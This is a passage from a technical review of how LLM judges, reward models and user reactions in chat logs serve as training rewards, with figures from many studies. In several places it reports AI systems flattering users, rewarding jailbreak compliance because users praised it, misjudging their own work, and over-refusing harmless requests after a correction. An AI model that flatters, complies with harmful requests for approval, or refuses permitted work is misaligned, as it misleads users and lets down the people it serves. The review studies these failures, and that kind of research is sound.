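General-purpose judges can be sensitive to even smaller changes. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues at RAND, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. One group of tests changed only blank lines, spaces and indentation. The judges did worst on these tests in two of the three benchmarks that included them, and did better on paraphrases. But each test had only ten samples, so a single changed verdict moves a judge's score by 10 percentage points.

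### Features that judges overvalue

Robustness to rewording is useful only if the judge scores text on the right qualities. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five features common in text written by language models: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness.

For each feature, they had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate it, then rewrite the result to take the feature out again. They compared these two rewrites, so that any traces of rewriting would be in both. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the majority decided. The researchers then measured two things:

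- skew, the share of pairs in which a model prefers the exaggerated version
- miscalibration, the share of pairs in which the model disagrees with the human majority

Four reward models' preferences differed from people's in 39.4% of cases on average. Random choice would differ in 50%, and the reward models did worse than that on vagueness and jargon. They also preferred lists in 89.5% of pairs, but this strong preference was not in itself an error, because people mostly liked the lists too and miscalibration on this feature was only about 15%.

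Bharadwaj and colleagues also used Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges. The models chose the sycophantic answer in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it in about 50%. One such answer in the paper opens with "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" A policy trained on these judgements could learn to flatter users even if no user had rewarded flattery. The tests covered only single questions in English, and the questions used to test vagueness were mostly scientific, where a vague answer is clearly worse.

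For the reward models, part of the cause is in the training data. In a sample of 2,500 preference pairs, when only one response contained a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time; for jargon, the figure was 54.4%. The models seem to have exaggerated such patterns. On the rewritten pairs, the features had an average correlation of −0.12 with human preferences and +0.36 with a reward model's preferences.

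### Order and length

Position bias is a tendency to favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt. A developer can measure it by presenting each pair of responses twice, swapping their order the second time. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) did this in several languages. In English, judges picked the first response in both orders in 18.9% of comparisons, and the second in both orders in 2.2%. Their choices were consistent in 60.3% of comparisons in English and 73.4% in Urdu.

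Newer and larger models can have the same problem, especially with long texts. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.2 gave contradictory judgements after a swap for 55.6% of pairs in one of two datasets.

Length bias is harder to assess, because a longer answer may be better. *PRIMEAPE* therefore compares judges with people. GPT-4o-mini favoured longer responses by 11.3 points more than the human annotators did, and Llama-3.3-70B by 9.9 points more, but two small models favoured them slightly less. When people called a pair a tie and the judge did not, the judge picked the longer response in 68.7% of cases. That share ranged from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish.

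People also prefer longer responses. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which covers spoken dialogue, the length bias was 12.9 points for human judges and 17.3 for LLM judges. A judge that ignored length might therefore match human preferences less closely. However, LLM judges have also accepted empty answers as correct.

### Negation, and asking for the worse answer

Few studies have directly tested how LLM judges handle negation. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tests judges on altered source documents, but only 15 of its cases change negation or modality (words such as "may" and "must"), compared with 103 that replace one named thing with another.

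*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct test on text. It used 500 medical conversations from the HealthBench benchmark, each with a criterion written by clinicians. A small model, Mistral-7B, wrote one response to satisfy each criterion and one to violate it. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, saw each response separately, and its verdict reversed between the two as it should in only 37.7% of 493 valid pairs.

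Bagaria and colleagues then kept the response fixed and had Mistral-7B reverse the criterion. The verdict flipped for 16.8% of Gemma's responses and 32.2% of Llama's, compared with the 50% expected if verdicts were random.

These figures may exaggerate the judge's failure. For example, if the original criterion is "recommends exercise" and the reversed one is "advises against exercise", a response that never mentions exercise meets neither, so the judge is right to give the same verdict on both. Mistral-7B may also have written some reversals badly, although the researchers checked their quality. The two versions can differ in much more than the word "not", so the test covers reversed meaning in general.

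Stronger judges have done better on a related task. Dev and colleagues edited transcripts of AI agents so that the agents broke a rule, then checked whether judges noticed. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick were right on 14 of 16 transcripts, and Claude Opus 4.5 on 11.

A test with images isolates negation in the question more cleanly. *NegT2IBench* (2026) gave judges the same check in a positive and a negated form, so the answer should always reverse. Qwen3-VL-32B reversed its answer on 77.5% of checks and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 40.7%. The smaller model mostly repeated its answer to the positive form. Negative wording lowered agreement by 7.8 to 18.8 points for the six instruction-tuned judges in the test. Larger size did not prevent the drop, as the two largest judges lost 7.8 and 16.9 points. Judges that read text may behave differently.

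Negation matters for rubrics because some criteria describe faults and carry negative points. The grading prompt in *RubricHub* (2026) explains how to handle them. For example, if a user asks whether smoking is healthy and the assistant correctly says no, the response does not meet the criterion "fails to give the user accurate information". A judge that marks the criterion as met because the response is good would subtract points from a correct answer, which is a false reject. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) uses a prompt with the same warning. Neither prompt shows how often judges make this mistake.

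Developers can also ask the judge which answer is worse instead of which is better. Song and colleagues tried this on 350 pairs of answers from JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively better. They changed only the goal sentence and the verdict labels, presented every pair in both orders, and counted the judge as correct only if it was right in both.

| Judge | Accuracy when asked for the better answer | Accuracy when asked for the worse answer |
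|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.7% | 66.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 57.1% | 59.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.0% | 66.0% |

A perfectly consistent judge would have the same accuracy in both columns. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right on 210 pairs with one question and 231 with the other, so its result changed on at least 21 pairs. The true number could be much higher, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the totals. Song and colleagues don't report agreement for each pair.

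Asking judges for the worse answer instead of the better one seems to help most in mathematics and reasoning, perhaps because one clear mistake is enough to identify the worse answer, or because judges tend to approve of what they read. The study doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and it used judges from 2024. Until someone repeats it with current models, a developer should test both questions before choosing one.

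### How "goblin" spread through OpenAI's models

Most of these tests examine only the judge's verdict. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces how a reward with an unintended preference affected models that the public used.

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar. OpenAI checked for verbal habits and found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. This didn't seem alarming at the time. The increase with GPT-5.4 was larger. A second investigation found that the words were concentrated among users who had selected the "Nerdy" personality, which told the model to be playful and undercut pretension.

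The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. The personality's instructions explained some of the whimsy, but OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying it.

OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare responses from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out, scoring those with either word higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

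OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were in the prompt, but mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions, because reinforcement learning had changed weights that the model uses in every setting. OpenAI says the habit can also spread when developers reuse a model's responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

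OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of training data. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, but it had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so it used creature words more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI added an instruction to the model's prompt in Codex to suppress these words.

This is good evidence that a small, systematic preference in a reward can change a deployed model and spread beyond the setting where the developer applied the reward. It doesn't prove that LLM judges cause this, because OpenAI doesn't say what kind of system computed the Nerdy reward. OpenAI also doesn't report a training run that differed only in leaving this reward out. The case was unusually easy to investigate because mentions of goblins are easy to count, whereas a reward that favoured vague or flattering answers would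 leave no single word to search for.

### What the remedies achieve

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* argues that post-training is robust to erroneous rewards, which would make many remedies unnecessary. This is most plausible when the errors are random. But the Nerdy reward's errors were systematic, mostly favouring the same words. A judge that prefers flattery or length also makes systematic errors, so these biases need correcting.

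To address position bias, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends asking the judge twice, with the order of the responses swapped the second time, and recording a tie if the two verdicts differ. This doubles the number of judge calls, and at the consistency that *PRIMEAPE* measured in English, about four in ten comparisons would yield no preference. Swapping also has no effect on other biases. For example, a judge that always picks the longer response gives the same verdict in either order.

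Developers can take the majority vote of a panel of judges. Ba and colleagues found that panels still make many errors, because models trained on similar data can agree for the same wrong reason. Seventeen judges voting together were wrong on 34.3% of comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two answers, and on 23.0% of items based on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Some of the Chatbot Arena errors may reflect differences in taste among users.

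Ba and colleagues estimate how risky each verdict is without the correct label. Their score rises when the panel of judges is split, when one judge's confidence doesn't fit the pattern of the others, and when a change such as swapping the answers would shift the result. Among the half of items with the lowest scores, the error rate was 19.5% for Chatbot Arena and 6.2% for MMLU. A developer could train on that half and have people judge the rest.

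Rubrics replace one broad judgement with several narrow ones. Dev and colleagues found judges more robust on two benchmarks that required yes-or-no verdicts than on one that required essay scores from 1 to 6. However, an exact score is harder to match than a yes-or-no verdict, and the judges' essay scores were off by less than half a point on average. Strong judges also misapply explicit criteria. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes a rubric that required output in Chinese, where DeepSeek V4 Pro accepted English because the user had written in English.

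Reference answers give the judge something to compare a response with. In Song and colleagues' tests, all three judges were less accurate with the short prompt, which omits the instruction to write a reference answer first. The long prompt also contained other guidance, so the reference answer may not explain the whole difference. References can also conflict with what a judge has learned. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaces correct references with wrong ones to test whether judges still grade by the reference, and describes failures caused by the judge's own knowledge. This could matter when a reference contains news from after the judge's training.

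Training on altered examples has the most detailed results, though for reward models rather than prompted judges. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give a response $y$ and its paraphrase $\tilde y$ similar scores:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r_\phi(x,y)-s\big)^2+\alpha\big(r_\phi(x,y)-r_\phi(x,\tilde y)\big)^2\Big]$$

The first term keeps the model's score close to the label $s$, and the second, with strength $\alpha = 10$, penalises any difference between the two versions. The table compares the percent accuracy of the resulting model with that of a standard reward model.

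| Category | Standard, original items | Standard, altered items | With penalty, original items | With penalty, altered items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 |

The penalty reduced accuracy on the original items in every category, but improved accuracy on altered items in every category except safety. Accuracy also improved on alterations very different from paraphrases, such as added quotation marks, so the model had learned more than just to ignore synonyms.

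Bharadwaj and colleagues targeted particular features instead. They took preference pairs in which neither response had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response, and trained reward models to prefer the unaltered response. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and accuracy on RewardBench barely changed. Miscalibration fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The reward models had already chosen the sycophantic version less often than people did, and the new examples widened that gap.

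Correcting for length can have a similar downside. In *Patterning in Practice* (2026), reducing a reward model's preference for long responses made it much worse at recognising when a full answer is better than a refusal. Refusals are usually short, and the correction had reduced the influence of training pairs in which a long, helpful answer beat a refusal.

Wu and colleagues also checked whether a more robust reward model leads to better responses. They generated 64 responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward, or fine-tuned a model on the responses selected this way. The responses chosen by the reward model with the penalty won up to 59% of comparisons with those chosen by the standard reward model. Llama-3-70B judged the comparisons, and it had also written the paraphrases used in training. The result held when they controlled for length, but they didn't confirm it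 with human judges.

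## Reading satisfaction out of chat logs

An LLM judge usually scores the assistant's response. A developer can also have a language model judge from the user's next message whether the user was satisfied. This brings the user's opinion back into the reward, but it can add errors if the model misreads the message.

Most of this research uses two public collections of conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes largely from people testing and comparing chatbots. WildChat comes from people who got free access to OpenAI's GPT models in exchange for sharing their conversations.

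### Five kinds of reply

In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend sort user replies into praise and four kinds of negative feedback. One author read the first 300 conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, left out those that were offensive or not in English, and found 101 pieces of feedback in 77 of the remaining 223.

| Kind of reply | What the user does | Example | Number found |
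|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | Repeats or rewords the request | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 |
| Request for clarification | Asks for something the response should have included, or doubts it | "Are you sure?" | 24 |
| Correction | Says the response was wrong and how to fix it | "No, I wanted you to..." | 18 |
| Complaint without correction | Says only that the response was wrong | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
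| Praise | Says the response was good, or thanks the assistant | "Thank you!" | 9 |

The definition of praise includes thanks, so when a user gives up and thanks the assistant only for its effort, the message can count as praise even if the reader follows the scheme perfectly. A more accurate reader won't remove this false accept, and a model trained on such labels will learn it.

A second person labelled the first 100 conversations again. The two agreed on what counted as feedback with a Cohen's kappa of 0.65. Kappa corrects the observed agreement $p_o$ for the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

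$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For example, two people who agree on 85% of messages when they would agree on 57% by chance have a kappa of 0.65.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues then prompted Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight language model, to find and classify feedback automatically. It marked 134 passages in the conversations they had already labelled. Only 58 matched feedback that the annotator had found, and 38 of those were in the right category. Most of its errors were in deciding whether a message was feedback, and it never confused praise with negative feedback.

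Asking Mixtral to look for satisfaction directly worked much worse. When the researchers removed the categories and asked it to find signs of satisfaction and rate them from 1 to 5, it marked 693 passages, none of which matched the annotator's. It often picked the user's opening request, which comes before there is any response to judge.

### One ambiguous message

One of Mixtral's apparent mistakes is debatable. A user told a chatbot, "I am interested to know how you work." The chatbot said it was a language model trained on a large dataset of text, and invited specific questions. The user then asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?"

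Mixtral labelled the user's message as a request for clarification. That label is right if the user had wanted practical details from the start, because the first response left them out. The annotator read the message as a new request, in which case the user was accepting the chatbot's invitation and the message contains no feedback.

The user's words aren't enough to determine which reading is correct, but the choice matters once a developer reduces the five categories to approval and disapproval. Mixtral's label would count as disapproval, and training on it would make the policy less likely to give a reasonable answer. With the annotator's label, the developer would leave the response out of the training data.

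### Finding feedback in whole conversations

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi used the same scheme to label every user message after the first in 109 conversations, 75 from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 34 from WildChat. Two of them labelled about half of the conversations independently. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback, 0.74 on whether it contained praise, negative feedback or neither, and 0.60 on the exact kind of feedback. People can therefore apply the scheme fairly consistently.

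They then tested GPT-4o-mini with a prompt that included worked examples. In the sparse setting, it received short excerpts built around feedback that annotators had already found. In the dense setting, it had to label every message in a conversation. Precision and recall in the table refer to detecting feedback of any kind.

| Setting | Accuracy, feedback or none | Precision | Recall | Accuracy, praise, negative or none |
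|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 81.1% | 100.0% | 69.2% | 60.2% |
| Dense | 41.6% | 61.1% | 35.9% | 55.4% |

The dense result is worse than it looks because about 67% of the messages in that test contained feedback. A program that labelled every message as feedback would have been 67% accurate. The messages that GPT-4o-mini flagged were slightly less likely to contain feedback than messages picked at random.

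These figures need some caution. The two dense accuracies, 41.6% and 55.4%, can't come from the same count, because anyone who correctly labels a message as praise, negative or neither has also correctly decided whether it contains feedback. GPT-4o-mini is also a small model from 2024, and newer ones may well do better.

Praise is especially easy to misclassify because it is so rare. In the dense three-way test, only 25.8% of the messages that GPT-4o-mini labelled as praise were praise. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to classify the user messages in WildChat and found that praise made up 1.25% of them, or about 1.7% excluding opening requests.

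Suppose a classifier catches 14 of those 17 messages and mistakes 2% of the other 983 for praise. It would classify about 98% of all messages correctly, but about 20 of its 34 praise labels, or 59%, would be wrong.

### Praise for the wrong thing

Rewarding a response that a user praised can be a mistake, even when the reader recognises the praise correctly. Liu and colleagues found that many of the LMSYS prompts that led to praise were jailbreaking attempts, meaning attempts to get a model to break its safety rules. Users praised the model for complying, to encourage it to go further. A policy trained on this praise would learn to comply with harmful requests.

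The misuse was frequent enough to affect averages. The researchers had a language model score prompts on seven qualities, such as specificity and complexity. LMSYS prompts that led to praise averaged 0.181, compared with 0.311 for random prompts. In WildChat, prompts that led to praise scored slightly higher than random ones (0.331 and 0.314), perhaps because users were pleased with good answers to demanding requests. The reliability of praise therefore depends on who uses the service and why.

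In both collections, prompts that led to praise had slightly higher toxicity scores than random prompts. The scores came from Perspective API, which misjudges some dialects and identity words, so they would be weak evidence on their own. But when the researchers read the messages, they found that users often praised the model for answering inappropriate requests that it could have refused.

Users who praise a model's response to a jailbreak really are pleased, so a system that labels them satisfied is correct. Rewarding the response is a false accept only relative to the reward the developer intends, which should take other people's safety into account. A more accurate satisfaction detector would reward these responses more reliably.

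### What models learned from the labels

Don-Yehiya and colleagues ran Mixtral on all of LMSYS-Chat-1M and extracted about 174,000 pieces of feedback, roughly 15 negative for each positive one. They fine-tuned three models on 8,448 responses that users had praised. A human judge preferred the fine-tuned versions to the originals in 69% to 81.5% of comparisons.

Much of this gain didn't depend on the praise. The original models had never had chat training, so almost any conversations would have helped them. When the researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on randomly chosen chats instead, GPT-4 preferred it to the original in 75% of comparisons, versus 78% for the model trained on praised responses. Adding complaints and corrections with KTO, which doesn't need preference pairs, raised the win rate from 78% to 79%.

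Liu and colleagues repeated the KTO experiment and also tried to use the content of the feedback. They had GPT-4o-mini write two sets of new answers to requests that had drawn negative feedback, one from the request alone and the other from the request, the original response and the user's feedback. They then trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, to imitate the new answers.

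MT-Bench has 80 short two-turn questions, and WildBench has longer, more detailed requests from real users. The table shows the scores after training on WildChat data. Higher is better on both benchmarks.

| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| KTO on positive and negative labels | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
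| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew negative feedback | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers that use the feedback | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

KTO training with these labels as the reward helped Mistral, which had no chat training, but did little for Vicuna, which had already been trained to chat. With LMSYS data, it reduced Vicuna's WildBench score from 26.0 to 21.3.

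Answers that used the feedback gave the best MT-Bench scores in the table but did worse on WildBench than answers written without it. The researchers suggest that learning to guess unspoken wishes makes a model follow explicit instructions less closely. For example, a user might ask for a pasta recipe and only later say it should be vegan. A model trained to answer the first request with the vegan recipe learns to add a condition that most users don't want.

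### When the message is unclear

In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on user reactions instead of training a policy on them directly. They first had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, classify the next user message in 10,000 WildChat exchanges. It labelled about 82% neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. They checked 200 by hand and found that most of the positive and negative labels were right.

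They then had gpt-oss-120b sort messages into five levels: rejection, correction, unclear, positive engagement and clear satisfaction. After two rounds of corrections, they discarded the messages that were still unclear, which left 186,000 labelled responses with scores $y$ from 1 (rejection) to 4 (clear satisfaction). The reward model, WildReward, learns the probability that a response's score is above each of the first three levels. Its reward is the expected score:

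$$R(x) = 1 + \sum_{k=1}^{3} P(y > k \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the conversation, the request and the response. If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, the reward is 2.8.

The prompt for the five-level classification has gpt-oss-120b judge satisfaction "based solely on the user's latest message". But an optional rule lets it label an unclear message as positive engagement if the assistant's response is of high quality, or as a rejection if the response is poor. The message stays unclear only if the response is average.

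When gpt-oss-120b applies this rule, the only information left from the user is that they wrote something. The label is an LLM judge's opinion of the response, including any bias the judge has towards features such as length or formatting. The question "Can I make you on my own computer?" would probably count as unclear, so the response would get a positive label if gpt-oss-120b rated the chatbot's explanation highly. Depending on the method, the same message can therefore count as negative feedback, positive feedback or none.

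Peng and colleagues don't report how many labels the rule for unclear messages produced, but their totals suggest it produced many. Positive messages made up about 6% of non-neutral messages in the first classification and about 24% in the final dataset, before the corrections. Both prompts count thanks and enthusiastic follow-up questions as positive, so the rule is the most obvious explanation for the increase.

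One of the two corrections relabelled an unclear message as positive if it was close in meaning to a positive one within two turns. This added about 12,310 positive examples. The researchers had checked the idea on 20 cases, and it held in 90% of them.

The other correction dealt with complaints about refusals. Users often object when a model rightly refuses a harmful request, and taking these complaints at face value would penalize the model for refusing. The researchers had gpt-oss-120b look for these cases among the negative labels and correct them. It changed only 572 labels, about 0.3% of the dataset.

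Those few labels had a large effect. The table shows how often a 4-billion-parameter version of WildReward picked the right response in two safety tests.

| Training data | Harmful request, refusal is right | Harmless request, answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| With corrected refusals | 90.4% | 72.0% |
| Without corrected refusals | 28.5% | 97.0% |

This is direct evidence that a reward model can learn a small, systematic error in users' reactions. The correction had a drawback, since the corrected model wrongly preferred a refusal for 28% of harmless requests. The correction applied only to negative labels, so praise for a successful jailbreak would still count as approval.

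Overall, WildReward did about as well as conventional reward models, some of them much larger. The table compares the 8-billion-parameter version with the best of eight conventional models on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | WildReward | Best conventional model |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0 | 95.1 |
| RM-Bench, hard items | 69.7 | 62.8 |
| PPE, human preferences | 62.5 | 64.6 |
| PPE, correctness | 65.6 | 64.4 |
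| JudgeBench | 66.0 | 70.2 |

WildReward did best on the hard RM-Bench items, where style is misleading about which response is correct. The researchers attribute this to users who complain about long, wrong answers. That is plausible, but gpt-oss-120b may also have contributed by judging correctness when the user's message was unclear.

The researchers then used WildReward to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with online DPO. In this method, the policy generates new responses during training and the reward model selects the best and worst of each set. The average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 using ArmoRM, a conventional reward model. The largest gains were on two benchmarks judged by GPT-4o-mini, but scores on two mathematics tests also improved.

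A reward model built from chat logs can improve a policy. The results don't show how much of the improvement comes from users' reactions, because the researchers tested WildReward with each correction removed but not with the rule for unclear messages removed. A developer could measure this by comparing a reward model trained only on clear messages with one trained only on labels produced by the rule.

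### Feedback that judges can't replace

An automated judge can safely replace the user only if it detects the same faults. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that it often doesn't. The paper is partly a reply to Liu and colleagues, who found that answers written with feedback were often no better than answers written without it.

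To know for certain what was wrong with a response, they inserted the errors themselves. They took answers by OpenAI's o3 to 500 difficult questions, mostly on programming, mathematics and logic. Gemini 3 Flash made four corrupted versions of each answer by reversing a cause and its effect, removing a crucial detail, swapping a name or number, or inverting a logical condition. One corrupted version changes a database command that deletes inactive accounts into one that deletes every account.

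Gemini 3 Flash also wrote a short user comment explaining how to fix each error. Two models then revised the corrupted answers, once with the comment and once without. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which saw the comment in both cases, checked whether the revision had fixed the problem. The researchers repeated the test on 1,000 pieces of feedback from real conversations.

| Test | Gemini 3 Flash, no feedback | Gemini 3 Flash, with feedback | Qwen3-8B, no feedback | Qwen3-8B, with feedback |
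|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted answers | 86.3% | 95.6% | 49.2% | 80.8% |
| Real conversations | 70% | 89% | 26% | 53% |

Feedback helped both models in both tests, and helped the smaller model more. Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared the two revisions without seeing the feedback, as an ordinary judge would. In real conversations, it preferred the revision written without feedback in 55.4% of comparisons for Gemini 3 Flash and 51.8% for Qwen3-8B.

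This preference could be reasonable when both revisions fix the problem. The researchers therefore looked only at cases where, according to the first check, the revision with feedback had fixed the problem and the other had not. In real conversations, the judge chose the fixed answer in only 34% of 215 cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% of 274 cases for Qwen3-8B.

The main weakness of the 34% and 54% figures is the first check. Human annotators who reviewed its verdicts on 63 real cases agreed with it at a kappa of only 0.24. Some of the "fixed" answers may therefore not have been fixed, and the judge may have been right to reject them. Real feedback is also often too vague to show what a correct fix would be.

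The corrupted answers provide better evidence because the error is known and annotators agreed with the check at a kappa of 0.81. On these answers, the judge chose the fixed version in 54.6% of 205 cases for Gemini 3 Flash and about 81% of 574 cases for Qwen3-8B. The lower figure comes from errors that Gemini 3 Flash couldn't fix without help, and Gemini 3.1 Pro apparently had trouble detecting many of them too.

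The judge could detect the errors when it compared each original answer with its corrupted version, choosing the original at least 96.6% of the time. This comparison was easier because the two texts differed only in the error, while two separate revisions also differ in wording and format. Revisions written without feedback made more changes to style and fewer to content, which may have distracted the judge.

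Another test suggests that models are worse at judging errors they can't fix. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen3-8B's revisions, it chose the fixed one in 87.7% of cases where it could correct the original error unaided, but in only 72.2% of cases where it had needed feedback. Replacing an unclear reaction with a judge's opinion is therefore least reliable for the errors where a user's help would be most valuable.

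### Useful comments and unsafe rewards

These results support the claim that the content of feedback helps a model revise a response, but not the use of its polarity (whether it is positive or negative) as a reward. Don-Yehiya and colleagues revised responses but didn't train a model, although they expect their findings to hold in training. They also left out praise.

The researchers also selected the feedback carefully. The comments on corrupted answers were always right, because the model that wrote them had introduced the error. For real conversations, the researchers had Gemini 3 Flash remove feedback that reflected one user's taste or situation, such as the request for a vegan recipe, and only 47.9% passed. A developer who rewarded polarity without this filter would penalise many responses for not meeting needs the user hadn't mentioned.

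When comments on part of the corrupted set said only that the answer was wrong, Gemini 3 Flash fixed 89.7% of errors and Qwen3-8B fixed 59.5%. That is roughly a third of the gain from a full explanation. So even when a negative verdict is correct, a polarity label discards most of the useful information, which is in the explanation.

Developers can keep this information by turning feedback into preference pairs. Peng and colleagues list *WildFeedback* (2024) among projects that rewrite responses after negative feedback and train on the results with DPO. Don-Yehiya and colleagues cite *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) as an example of training on users' spontaneous feedback.

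Jin and colleagues at Meta tested this approach in detail. They found that in 26.5% of user messages in WildChat, the user tried a request again and gave some feedback. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct use the feedback to rewrite its response, then paired the rewrite, as the preferred response, with the original. They trained the model on these pairs with DPO, adding a summary of each user's preferences to the prompt.

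OpenAI's o3 then compared the trained model's responses with the original ChatGPT responses, taking each user's history into account. The model's win rate rose from 32.5% to 52.0%. In a small study, people preferred its responses to the untrained Llama's in 72.6% of comparisons.

Much of the gain didn't require the feedback. Training on responses that Llama rewrote without seeing the original or the feedback raised the win rate to 46.3%. The link to real users is also indirect. The researchers had Llama replace all the assistant's responses to avoid training on ChatGPT's text, so the feedback was about responses that were no longer in the training data, although Llama saw the surrounding conversation when it wrote the replacements.

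Filtering made an even larger difference. The researchers used a reward model to discard rewrites that scored lower than the original, and removed other low-quality examples. Training improved results by 23.4 points in the user-based evaluation and 17.7 points on standard benchmarks with filtering, but by only 2.5 and 3.3 points without it. The researchers attribute the smaller gains partly to harmful feedback and feedback that contradicts the user's earlier request.

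They also reported better reasoning after training on feedback about mathematical errors, with average accuracy on four benchmarks rising from 26.5% to 31.8%. But the users were simulated, and their comments, such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error", were based on human annotations of where each solution went wrong. The result therefore doesn't show what happens when users are mistaken, sarcastic or polite.

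The filter brings an automated judge, the reward model, back into the process. It can remove a rewrite that follows harmful feedback, but it may also discard one that fixes an error the reward model can't detect. A developer can estimate how often this happens by having experts check a sample of the discarded rewrites, particularly those where the user identified a specific mistake.

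## A small model trained every night on its users' reactions

Chat-log studies train on thousands of reactions at once, so they can't show the effect of one misread message. Kongsilp ran an experiment small enough to trace that effect, training a shopping agent every night on the attempts that a judge accepted and testing it every morning. With one version of the judge, three of five runs collapsed after the first night because the judge had mistaken one to three polite messages for approval when the users were giving up.

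### The daily loop

The agent is Qwen3-0.6B, an open-weight language model with 0.6 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone. Training leaves its original weights fixed and changes only a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights.

Most of the experiments use WebShop, a simulated online shop, in a version with 1,000 products. Each day has four steps:

1. The agent works through 30 shopping requests. It searches and clicks until it buys something or reaches the limit of 15 steps.
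2. A simulated user reacts to each attempt.
3. A judge decides which attempts become lessons, meaning examples for the agent to imitate.
4. Overnight, the system fine-tunes the adapter on the new lessons and on recent ones from earlier days.

The system uses the judge's verdict as the reward signal, in the form of a filter. If the judge rejects an attempt, the agent gets one retry. If the judge accepts the retry, the retry becomes a lesson, and the system also pairs it with the rejected attempt for DPO.

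WebShop scores each purchase from 0 to 1 by how well it matches the request, and an attempt without a purchase scores 0. Kongsilp counts anything below 0.5 as a failure. The exam score is 100 times the average WebShop score on 50 requests that the agent never trains on.

A higher exam score mostly means the agent has learned to finish a purchase. Before training, it bought something on 19% of exam tasks. After two weeks of training on attempts that had truly succeeded, it bought something on 99%, but the products matched the requests no better than before. In the runs that collapsed, the agent had almost stopped buying.

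### Who should judge the day's work?

Kongsilp first compared five conditions over 14 days, with five runs of each (one self-judging run crashed).

| Judge | What the verdict depends on | Average exam score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | WebShop's own score | 63.2 |
| Stated verdict | The kind of reaction the simulated user chose, with no reading errors | 41.6 |
| Self-judgement | The agent's review of its own attempt | 27.0 |
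| Self-judgement with feedback | The same review, plus the user's words | 23.1 |
| None | No training | 14.2 |

The self-judging agents improved quickly, averaging 55 on day 7 without the user's words and 45 with them, but every run then declined. Kongsilp ran the version with feedback for a year in five new runs, which ended at an average of 5. A single run trained on true outcomes stayed between 55 and 64 from the third week on. Adapters designed to protect earlier learning didn't stop the decline.

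The stated verdict never counted a failure as a success, but it produced at most seven lessons per run over two weeks. The simulated user said "perfect" only after an exact match and said nothing a fifth of the time. Three runs reached 54 to 61, and two stayed near their starting level.

### A reader that sees only the reaction

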